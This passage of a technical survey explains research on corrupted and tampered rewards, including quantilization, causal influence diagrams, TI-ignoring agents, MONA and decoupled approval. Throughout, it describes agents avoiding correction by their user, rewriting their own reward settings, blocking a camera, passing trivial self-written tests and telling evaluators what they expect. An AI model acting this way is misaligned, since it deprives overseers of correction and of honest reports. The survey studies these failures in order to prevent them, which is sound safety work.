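An ordinary reinforcement learner would see only each room's report on itself, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. Since at most one room is corrupt, either all four reports are correct or exactly one is wrong, which leaves five possible reward functions. Decoupled feedback leaves only one, because the reports from three rooms agree on every reward.

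In general, the agent can recover the true reward function if every state $s'$ meets at least one of two conditions:

- A state that the agent knows to be safe reports on $s'$.
- More than $2q$ states report on $s'$.

If two of the four rooms could be corrupt, two false reports might tie with two true ones, and the robot would need a fifth room or one it knew to be safe. If it knew the hall was safe, it could rely on the hall's reports alone.

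Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions the agent learns the true rewards in a finite expected time, as long as it can get from any state to any other. The average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence then goes to zero. Their bound on the learning time is very loose because it assumes a random walk. For a 5 × 5 grid with five actions, the bound is nearly $10^{17}$ steps.

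They also work out which sources of feedback are likely to meet the conditions:

| Source of feedback | States the agent can learn about | Likely to meet the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The current one | Only if there is no corruption |
| Watching a person act | Those within a few steps | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Any that a story can describe | Yes, if enough states offer stories |
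| Careful human evaluations | Any | Yes, if the agent can receive them somewhere safe, such as a lab |

Agents in the second row, which includes inverse reinforcement learning, can also fail, although some researchers argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt what it uses only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two rooms. In one room, a robot always sees a person try to stay. The person may want to stay, or the robot's camera may be faulty and the person may be trying to leave. Both explanations predict the same movements between the rooms, and the person's actions in the other room have no effect, so the robot learns nothing there. If the camera is faulty but the robot thinks faults are rare, it stays in the wrong room forever. This example is much more contrived than the shower example, so such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement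 learners.

The majority vote works for faulty sensors because the fault depends on where the robot is, not on which room the report is about. If the robot's supervisor wrongly believes that showering is useful, the reports from every room will give the shower a 1 and the vote will be wrong. Votes among reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, may fail in the same way if the models share errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

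### Picking at random among good enough states

When an agent can't get feedback about other states, it can try less hard to maximize its reward. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

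In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there.

Under the easy-environment assumptions, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states reach the threshold, where $|S|$ is the number of states. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, with a true reward of 0 at worst, and the others are worth at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

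$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the regret per step to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one.

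| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Adding random actions to an ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't have the same effect as quantilizing. Suppose 99 actions lead to the shower, where the agent observes a false reward of 1, and one leads to a room where it correctly observes a reward of 0.99. An agent that prefers high observed rewards and sometimes acts at random will spend nearly all its time in the shower. A quantilizer chooses between the two rooms instead of among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the room with the correct reward.

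In most real tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantilizer, which chooses among policies that earn their reward in different states. Its guarantee may be much weaker, because an agent that travels between rewarding states spends little time in each. They say this quantilizer is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

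### A grid with one false tile

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler quantilizer in AIXIjs on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. One version acted at random 10% of the time, while the other, called softmax, chose higher-valued actions more often. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step:

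| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got an observed reward of about 0.92 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers' observed rewards were similar, but their true rewards were much higher, especially when there were several goals.

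The three thresholds should make no difference, since no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9. A uniformly random choice among the tiles above the threshold would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are close to these values, but two of the one-goal results are far below 0.45. The quantilizer with $\delta=0.8$ must have ended up on the corrupt tile in most of its runs. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goals, but they don't explain why.

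The experiment doesn't test the regret limit either, because the limit requires many good states and most tiles are worth only 0.1. The averages also obscure the risk in a single run. With four goals, an agent that chooses evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile has a one in five chance of picking the corrupt tile and staying there permanently.

### Quantilizing human behavior

Taylor's original quantilizer starts from a set of actions that people trust, such as human demonstrations, and picks one at random from the highest-scoring fraction. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth picks any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. So if the unmeasured harm from the demonstrators' actions averages 0.02, the unmeasured harm from the quantilizer's actions averages at most 0.2.

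*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the score may greatly overestimate an action's true value but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the underestimate has no limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in a driving task, a hopping task and a pinball game, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the flawed score. But a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball.

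Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common technique for language models, limits optimization in a similar way. The model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so any particular answer is at most $n$ times as likely as it would be with a single sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection becomes stricter, the true reward typically rises at first and then falls. It proposes tuning how strongly selection relies on the reward model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried a softer random choice among 75 candidate actions in robot models, which helped only modestly.

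Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted actions would come from and how designers would choose an acceptable risk. Making a quantilizer more selective seems to improve its performance until it fails, perhaps suddenly. Nothing in particular would lead a quantilizer to build successors that also quantilize.

### What a designer would have to know

A designer could plausibly provide some safe states, such as a lab with a carefully checked sensor. A particular limit on the number of corrupt states is harder to justify. Everitt and colleagues suggest that states where an agent has hijacked its reward may be rare, because reaching them may take a long and deliberate series of actions. They admit that assuming the agent can stay in any state is unrealistic outside toy problems, but think many practical tasks may have enough good states for a weaker version of this assumption to hold.

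Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that true reward changes gradually between nearby states while corrupt reward jumps. In one of their grids, true reward changes by at most 1 per step, but a corner next to a tile worth 7 shows 11. Their algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and replaces its reward with 6, the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted tiles. This raised the agent's average true reward from 48 to 64, the best possible, though the agent needed 1.8 times as many episodes as one that saw the true rewards. The designer has to supply a measure of distance between states under which true reward changes gradually. A false reward that rises gradually would escape detection, and a real but sudden reward, such as the one for checkmate, could be marked as corrupt.

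Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a harder case because the agent can use it anywhere. Everitt and colleagues assume that each state's corruption is fixed, and leave open what happens when the agent can change it. One could model the box by splitting every state into two versions, one with the box on and one with it off, but then up to half of all states would be corrupt. Even if the other assumptions held, the upper bound on a quantilizer's regret would be 0.91. A majority vote needs more than $2q$ reports about a state, and no state could have that many. The agent would have to rely on safe states where the box is off, and it could recognize those only if the box did not alter its other observations.

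## Causal diagrams of reward tampering

In a corrupt-reward decision process, an agent can enter a state with a false reward, but it can't make a true reward false. Everitt and colleagues remove that restriction in their paper on reward tampering, released in 2019 and revised in 2021, by letting the agent's actions change the reward process. They then look for designs in which the agent has no reason to change it. To do this, they use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how a decision can affect an agent's utility.

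### Tracing a path from decision to utility

A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, its utilities, and chance variables, which cover everything else. An arrow into a chance variable or a utility marks a possible causal influence, while an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The program's utility is the user's fitness, but its only input is the step count from the user's fitness tracker. The diagram has arrows from the user's physical activity to both fitness and step count, from step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness.

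An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable if doing so is a means to more utility. For problems with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that a diagram allows such a goal for a variable $X$ only if a directed path runs from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility $U$:

$$D\dashrightarrow X\dashrightarrow U$$

No arrow leads from the recommendation to the step count or physical activity, so the program has no incentive to influence either, whatever the numbers are.

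The existence of a path proves much less. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, and the actual effect may be zero. A diagram can therefore rule an incentive out, but it can't show that one is present. That takes numbers, and *Agent Incentives* defines the incentive by a comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid\text{context}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid\text{context}]$$

The right side is the expected utility of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. The left side is the expected utility when the agent acts in the same way but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If the two sides differ for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

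Suppose a system recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. A calm post gets a click 50% of the time. An inflammatory post would get a click 40% of the time if the user stayed calm, but it makes the user angry, which raises the chance to 70%, so the system's optimal choice is to show it. If the user saw that post but stayed as calm as the other post would have left them, the chance of a click would fall from 70% to 40%, so the system has an incentive to influence the user's mood. If anger didn't affect clicks, the system would show the calm post and have no such incentive, even though the same diagram fits both cases.

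*Agent Incentives* proposes removing the path from the user's mood to the reward by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. The model has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data came from users whom earlier posts had angered, its predictions would reflect that manipulation. Training the model on posts offered one at a time would avoid this.

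The 2019 paper used a looser test, under which an agent has an incentive to control any variable that would be useful to control. By that test, the recommender has an incentive to control the opinions a user held before seeing any posts. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, objected that the test overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy, because it includes events the agent can't bring about. The 2021 definition counts only variables the agent can influence.

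It also leaves out side effects. A recommender that angers its users but gains no clicks by doing so has no incentive to anger them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of incentive that includes such side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates incentives from intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has a path from one of the agent's decisions to that outcome.

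### Two routes to a false reward

Everitt and colleagues analyze tampering with the implemented reward function, the program that computes the agent's reward, separately from tampering with the function's input. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

In a hypothetical case of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

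In the diagrams, these are different paths from an action $A_1$ to a later reward $R_2$:

| What the agent changes | Path |
|---|---|
| The state of the world, as the designers intend | $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$ |
| The implemented reward function | $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$ |
| The link between the world and the function's input | $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$ |

Here $S$ is the state, $\Theta^R$ holds the reward function's settings, $O$ is the observation that the function receives, and $\Theta^O$ describes how that observation depends on the world. A remedy has to cut the second and third paths while leaving the agent a reason to do its task.

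### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each design by reasoning about a small gridworld. A robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it observes the reward

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The robot's reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The robot can switch each setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on that setting's tile. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects both settings.

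A standard reinforcement-learning agent expects its reward at each future step to come from whatever reward function is in place at that step. It therefore avoids correction, changes both settings to +1 and collects everything.

Schmidhuber proposed a way out for his Gödel machines, which could rewrite their own reward functions. At time $k$, the agent scores every future state it predicts with the function it has now:

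$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. The robot no longer gains anything by making diamonds worth +1 later, because its current function scores the resulting diamonds at −1. But if someone else changes the function, the robot will work against its own earlier efforts, for instance by removing rocks it has just pushed into the goal. How it responds to this possibility depends on whether it plans for the change.

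A robot that does plan for this change is called TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency. It foresees that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds, which would be a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. In the diagram, its first action affects later reward through its own later action, along the path $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$. This is the realistic agent from Everitt's earlier work on self-modification.

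A TI-ignoring robot plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its present reward function. Its plan contains no path through the function's future settings, so it has no reason to change them or to stop the user from changing them. It walks past the user, who corrects it, and then gathers diamonds.

If we simplify the world to one rock and one diamond, the rewards per step come out as follows:

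| Agent | In the goal | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-ignoring robot succeeds partly because of the map's layout. The user stands directly below the robot's starting position, with a wall to one side, so the natural route to the rocks passes the user. The robot is indifferent to correction, so it has no reason to seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the same robot would collect rocks and never be corrected.

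Designers may also want an agent that guards its reward function, if they worry more about accidental changes than about the function being wrong. They may get either kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns the value of the policy it follows, may be TI-considering.

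In the diagram for the TI-considering robot, the robot at each step is a different player with its own reward function. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) studies interventions in diagrams with several agents and uses them to evaluate and modify the agents' incentives.

### The arrows left out

These conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state three of these absences as assumptions, which they say would be easy to miss without the diagrams.

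The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function's code, the agent may rewrite the code to convince them that it will cooperate.

It must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise the robot may change a setting because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. Only the TI-considering robot has this problem, since the TI-ignoring one plans as if it would never look at a later reward function.

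Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world regardless of the reward settings at the time. If the present function added a bonus for every future step at which the diamond setting was +1, either robot could have a reason to step on the diamond tile, even though it scored the future with that function.

Everitt and colleagues concede that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, a language model's reward function isn't private if its developers publish it.

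### Learning a function the agent can't influence

A direct learner, which is a kind of value learner, prepares for corrections, whereas the TI-ignoring robot only accepts them. The direct learner tries to maximize the intended reward function and uses whatever the user provides as evidence about that function. It can't tamper with the intended function, because the diagram has no arrow from its actions to that function.

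The agent can still influence the evidence. Under assumptions like the three above, every path from the user's data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. The data can help the agent only by guiding those actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds. It would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

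Suppose the agent initially assigns equal probability to "diamonds +1, rocks −1" and the reverse. Gathering either object then has an expected value of 0. If the agent asks a user who is right with probability $q$ and follows the answer, the expected value is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ per step, which is 0.8 for $q=0.9$ and 0.98 for $q=0.99$.

The difference of 0.18 per step gives the robot a reason to press the user for a more careful answer, by force if necessary. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an incentive to obtain information can lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully. A direct learner would refrain if it thought the intended reward function might penalize forceful interrogation enough, but neither candidate reward function in this example includes the user's welfare.

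The direct learner also needs a model of how the user's data depends on the intended reward function. It can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended rewards. Designers could assume that the user acts roughly rationally towards the intended goal, but tampered data won't fit that assumption. If the model is wrong, the learner may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

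The counterfactual learner does not need such a model. It predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the gridworld, this policy is to go to the user and stay there. A robot that has learned how the user changes the settings can predict that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect what it says. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. They can keep the agent from setting its own reward this way by asking it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had never switched it on. The agent may still write its own message, but doing so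 reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

This works only if the agent can learn how people choose reward functions and they would choose the same way under the harmless policy. Such an agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. To limit this risk, Everitt and colleagues suggest making either kind of learner TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

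### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

In an uninfluenceable learning process, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, the history $h$ matters only as evidence about the environment $\mu$, which determines the reward function $R$:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

In the career example, a child whose parents always agree satisfies this condition, because asking either parent reveals a fact about the world that was settled before the child asked.

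If the parents answer independently and each is equally likely to favor banker or doctor, the process is only unriggable. The odds of each career stay at one half whichever parent the child asks. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one in their gridworld. The harmless policy was to walk to the mother, so the right career was defined as the one she would name.

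| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer half the time. It scores badly there only because the designers decided that the mother's answer counts. If the father's answer had counted, it would have scored 5.2. The first two rows, with the pointless question and the avoided one, are stronger evidence.

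Armstrong and colleagues also prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. Any riggable process can lead an agent to choose such a policy if designers relabel the reward functions suitably.

A further theorem limits what uninfluenceability can guarantee. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same optimal behavior, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. For the parents who answer independently, the equivalent process assigns these reward functions:

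- If both would say "banker", 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.
- If both would say "doctor", the reverse.
- If they would disagree, half of each.

After the mother says "banker", the first and third cases are equally likely, and their rewards average to exactly the banker's reward. The same construction works for the chess player that flips a switch to be rewarded for losing. An agent that flips the switch can therefore have a formally uninfluenceable process, so designers also have to make the reward function depend on the right facts.

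Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, people have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Pictures on the lens

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the gridworld so that the robot and its reward function see only the four squares above and to the right of the robot. One tile adds a fake diamond to this view and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the robot, like pictures taped to its camera lens. A standard agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

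The robot needs the camera too, so blinding itself would deprive it of information it needs. That deterrent disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, which the robot could cover without losing any information.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. Such a reward function can give no reward to an agent that has visited the fake-diamond tile. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based function can always be defined that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In this gridworld, the robot would have to take one step up, then move right and stop. But a designer who knew the policy in such detail could program it directly. A history-based reward also can't prevent tampering with the reward function, because a replaced function can no longer penalize the agent.

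The other remedy follows Hibbard's proposal and bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, so the robot earns nothing for a fake diamond it remembers adding. This works only if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. They do in the gridworld, because the robot starts with a clear lens and can clear it again by adding a fifth picture.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose it takes the first number in the belief state, 0.9, as the probability that the diamond is in the goal. If further training reverses the order in which the model stores its numbers, the same belief earns a reward of 0.1. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent changes to its model, even improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no such aim as long as the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

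Everitt and colleagues show how to combine the remedies for both kinds of tampering. At time $t$, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{i>t}R(B_i;\Theta^R_t)$$

where $B_i$ is its predicted belief at step $i$, calculated with the model it has at time $t$. It uses its present model and its present reward function throughout, and it ignores later changes to both. Such a robot has no instrumental goal to fake diamonds, change its settings or avoid the user.

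The combination doesn't ensure that the reward function is correct. Without tampering with the function, an agent can still exploit one that rewards the wrong thing, or enter a state whose beliefs the function evaluates incorrectly. The paper contains no experiments with trained agents, and it assumes that the agent pursues the objective its designers gave it.

### Cutting the path in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the path criterion to the training of language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so paths run from each action to every later reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with

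$$r^I+r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent then has control incentives only over the state and rewards of the current step. It gains nothing by preparing to hijack a later reward.

The test used a version of the camera problem that Armstrong described in 2015. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward for both. The myopic agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended, but in the main test its approval signal came from a policy that already behaved well. The test shows that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera, but it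 doesn't show that human overseers could supply approval that good.

In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step was rewarded for valid and correct tests, and the second for passing them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but failed better, held-out tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced lower measured reward but better code. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.

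MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. It also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. If the overseer bases approval on what actually happened after an action, the causal path to later rewards reopens. An agent that learns only from plans its overseer can appreciate may also miss good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

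### When nobody can check the answer

The direct learner's reward depends on the intended function, which no one observes, but feedback in real training can depend only on what the evaluators can observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study how this limit affects an agent that answers questions. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one.

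In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to do the same. If all the engineer's labels are right, an honest agent gives the same answers and earns the same rewards as an "evaluation simulator", an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict. The two differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent reports the bug if it has found it, while the evaluation simulator calls the code correct.

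They prove that a training method that selects agents only by their behavior, and so does not favor one equally capable agent over another, may produce the simulator even if the feedback contains no errors. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, the simulator receives more reward than an honest agent, so every agent that is optimal under all conditions is a simulator.

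The first theorem shows that the simulator is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. A real training method might favor honest agents for some other reason, such as a preference for simpler solutions. Friedl and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. This supports applying the diagrams to very capable agents, but it takes the agent's goal as given. The first theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine an agent's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using as a source of feedback.

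## Decoupled approval and environments where feedback can be tampered with

Everitt and colleagues reasoned out what their agents would do in a gridworld. Testing such predictions on trained agents requires a simulator in which tampering is possible. Ordinary simulators rule it out because the program that runs the simulated world calculates the reward and passes it straight to the learning algorithm. Nothing the agent does in that world can alter the reward on its way, so an agent that never tampers there may just have lacked the opportunity.

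Designers can manually add an opportunity to tamper with feedback, as Aslanides did with his special tile. But then they also decide what tampering looks like and how much reward the agent gets for it.

### Rewards stored in blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, built at DeepMind, that has no separate reward channel. The agent has to read its feedback from objects in the world it moves through. The main such object is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the difference between their positions along one axis. To report a reward of 1, the program places the second block one unit from the first block's original position.

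The agent can push, carry or throw either block. Suppose the first block is at 0 and the true reward is 1 at every step. If the agent pushes the second block from 1 to 51, it reads a reward of 51 once, and the program moves the block back to 1 at the next report. If it pushes the first block to −50 instead, it also reads 51, but every later report is 50 too high because the program still places the second block relative to the first one's old position.

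Kumar and colleagues define a corrupt feedback decision process, which extends the corrupt-reward version to any kind of feedback. The agent in state $s$ submits a query $k$, such as an action it would like a rating for. The supervisor's true answer is $\delta(s,k)$, and the agent reads

$$\tilde d=c(s',k,\delta(s,k))$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $c$ is the corruption function. In REALab nobody has to write $c$ down, because it follows from the physics of the blocks.

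The platform measures the true return, which the program calculates outside the simulated world and never shows to the agent. It also measures the gap between the number written to the blocks and the number the agent reads. Neither measure distinguishes deliberate tampering from an accidental collision, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent.

REALab's designers intend it as a unit test, which they describe as valid but incomplete. A design that tampers in REALab is a poor candidate for real use, but one that doesn't may still tamper elsewhere. REALab agents can do their usual task, collecting apples, without noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, and the experimenters had to move the blocks closer. Ring and Orseau's agent didn't need to make this discovery, because they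 assumed it already believed in the delusion box. A personal assistant, unlike a REALab agent, can't do its job without dealing with the person who rates it.

### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) used the platform to test a new training method. The agent learns from approval, a rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent favors the action with the highest rating and doesn't add up later ratings.

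Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering, since an action can still alter the rating that the agent reads for it. One fix would be for the supervisor to rate each action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to stop and wait at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. In each state the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks for a rating of the second, $k$. It then changes $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that determine its policy $\pi_\theta$, by

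$$\Delta\theta=\tilde d\,\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. A high rating for $k$ therefore makes the agent choose $k$ more often. The agent receives feedback here about other actions in its present state, rather than about other states as in the theory of decoupled feedback.

In an example from the paper, an agent can either work or tamper. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads next. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes tampering more likely. If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the gradient is +½ for tampering and −½ for working.

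An ordinary agent gets a rating for the action it carries out, so it reads 10 after tampering and 1 after working. Its average update is (10 × ½ − 1 × ½)/2 = 2.25, which pushes it towards tampering. For the decoupled agent, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action carried out | Action rated | Rating read | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
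| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average is −0.25, the same as it would be without corruption. The extra 10 points arrive only when the agent tampers, and the action it queries at those moments is as likely to be work as tampering, so the points push the policy equally hard toward each.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. If tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that doesn't depend on the query, the expected update splits into two parts:

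$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The expectation splits because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves only the first term, which contains no corruption.

The corruption cancels only on average. Single updates in the example are as large as 5.5, while the useful signal is 0.25, so an agent that tampers often would learn slowly.

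Uesato and colleagues also found that independent draws aren't enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in some periods and 10% in others, and the two kinds of period are equally common. It then asks about tampering mostly in the periods when it also tampers. Its ratings average 8.2 for tampering and only 2.8 for work, even though each pair of draws was independent. Giving more weight to actions that the agent was unlikely to ask about corrects this. The averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for work, which restores the true difference of 1.

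Corrected Q-learning favored work at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example from random starting points. This happened in 15 runs without the correction, and it never happened without decoupling.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. One exception they name is self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings only when the agent asks about those same actions.

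Suppose that in the example, tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of work. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, its average rating for tampering is $10p$, while work gets 1. The agent moves towards work if $p$ is below 0.1 and towards tampering if it is above. An ordinary agent would move towards tampering from any starting point. Decoupling therefore still helps when tampering is rare at first. Uesato and colleagues suspected this but didn't prove a general result.

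Lasting effects are worse. If one act of tampering permanently added 10 to ratings of tampering, every later query about it would return 10, whatever the agent was doing at the time. A single accident during exploration would be enough to cause this. A permanent shift in all ratings still cancels, as when the agent moves the first block in REALab. But if a personal assistant happens to get its user hooked on a game, the user may then rate game recommendations above everything else. The assistant had no incentive to cause this change, but from then on it learns from the changed user's ratings.

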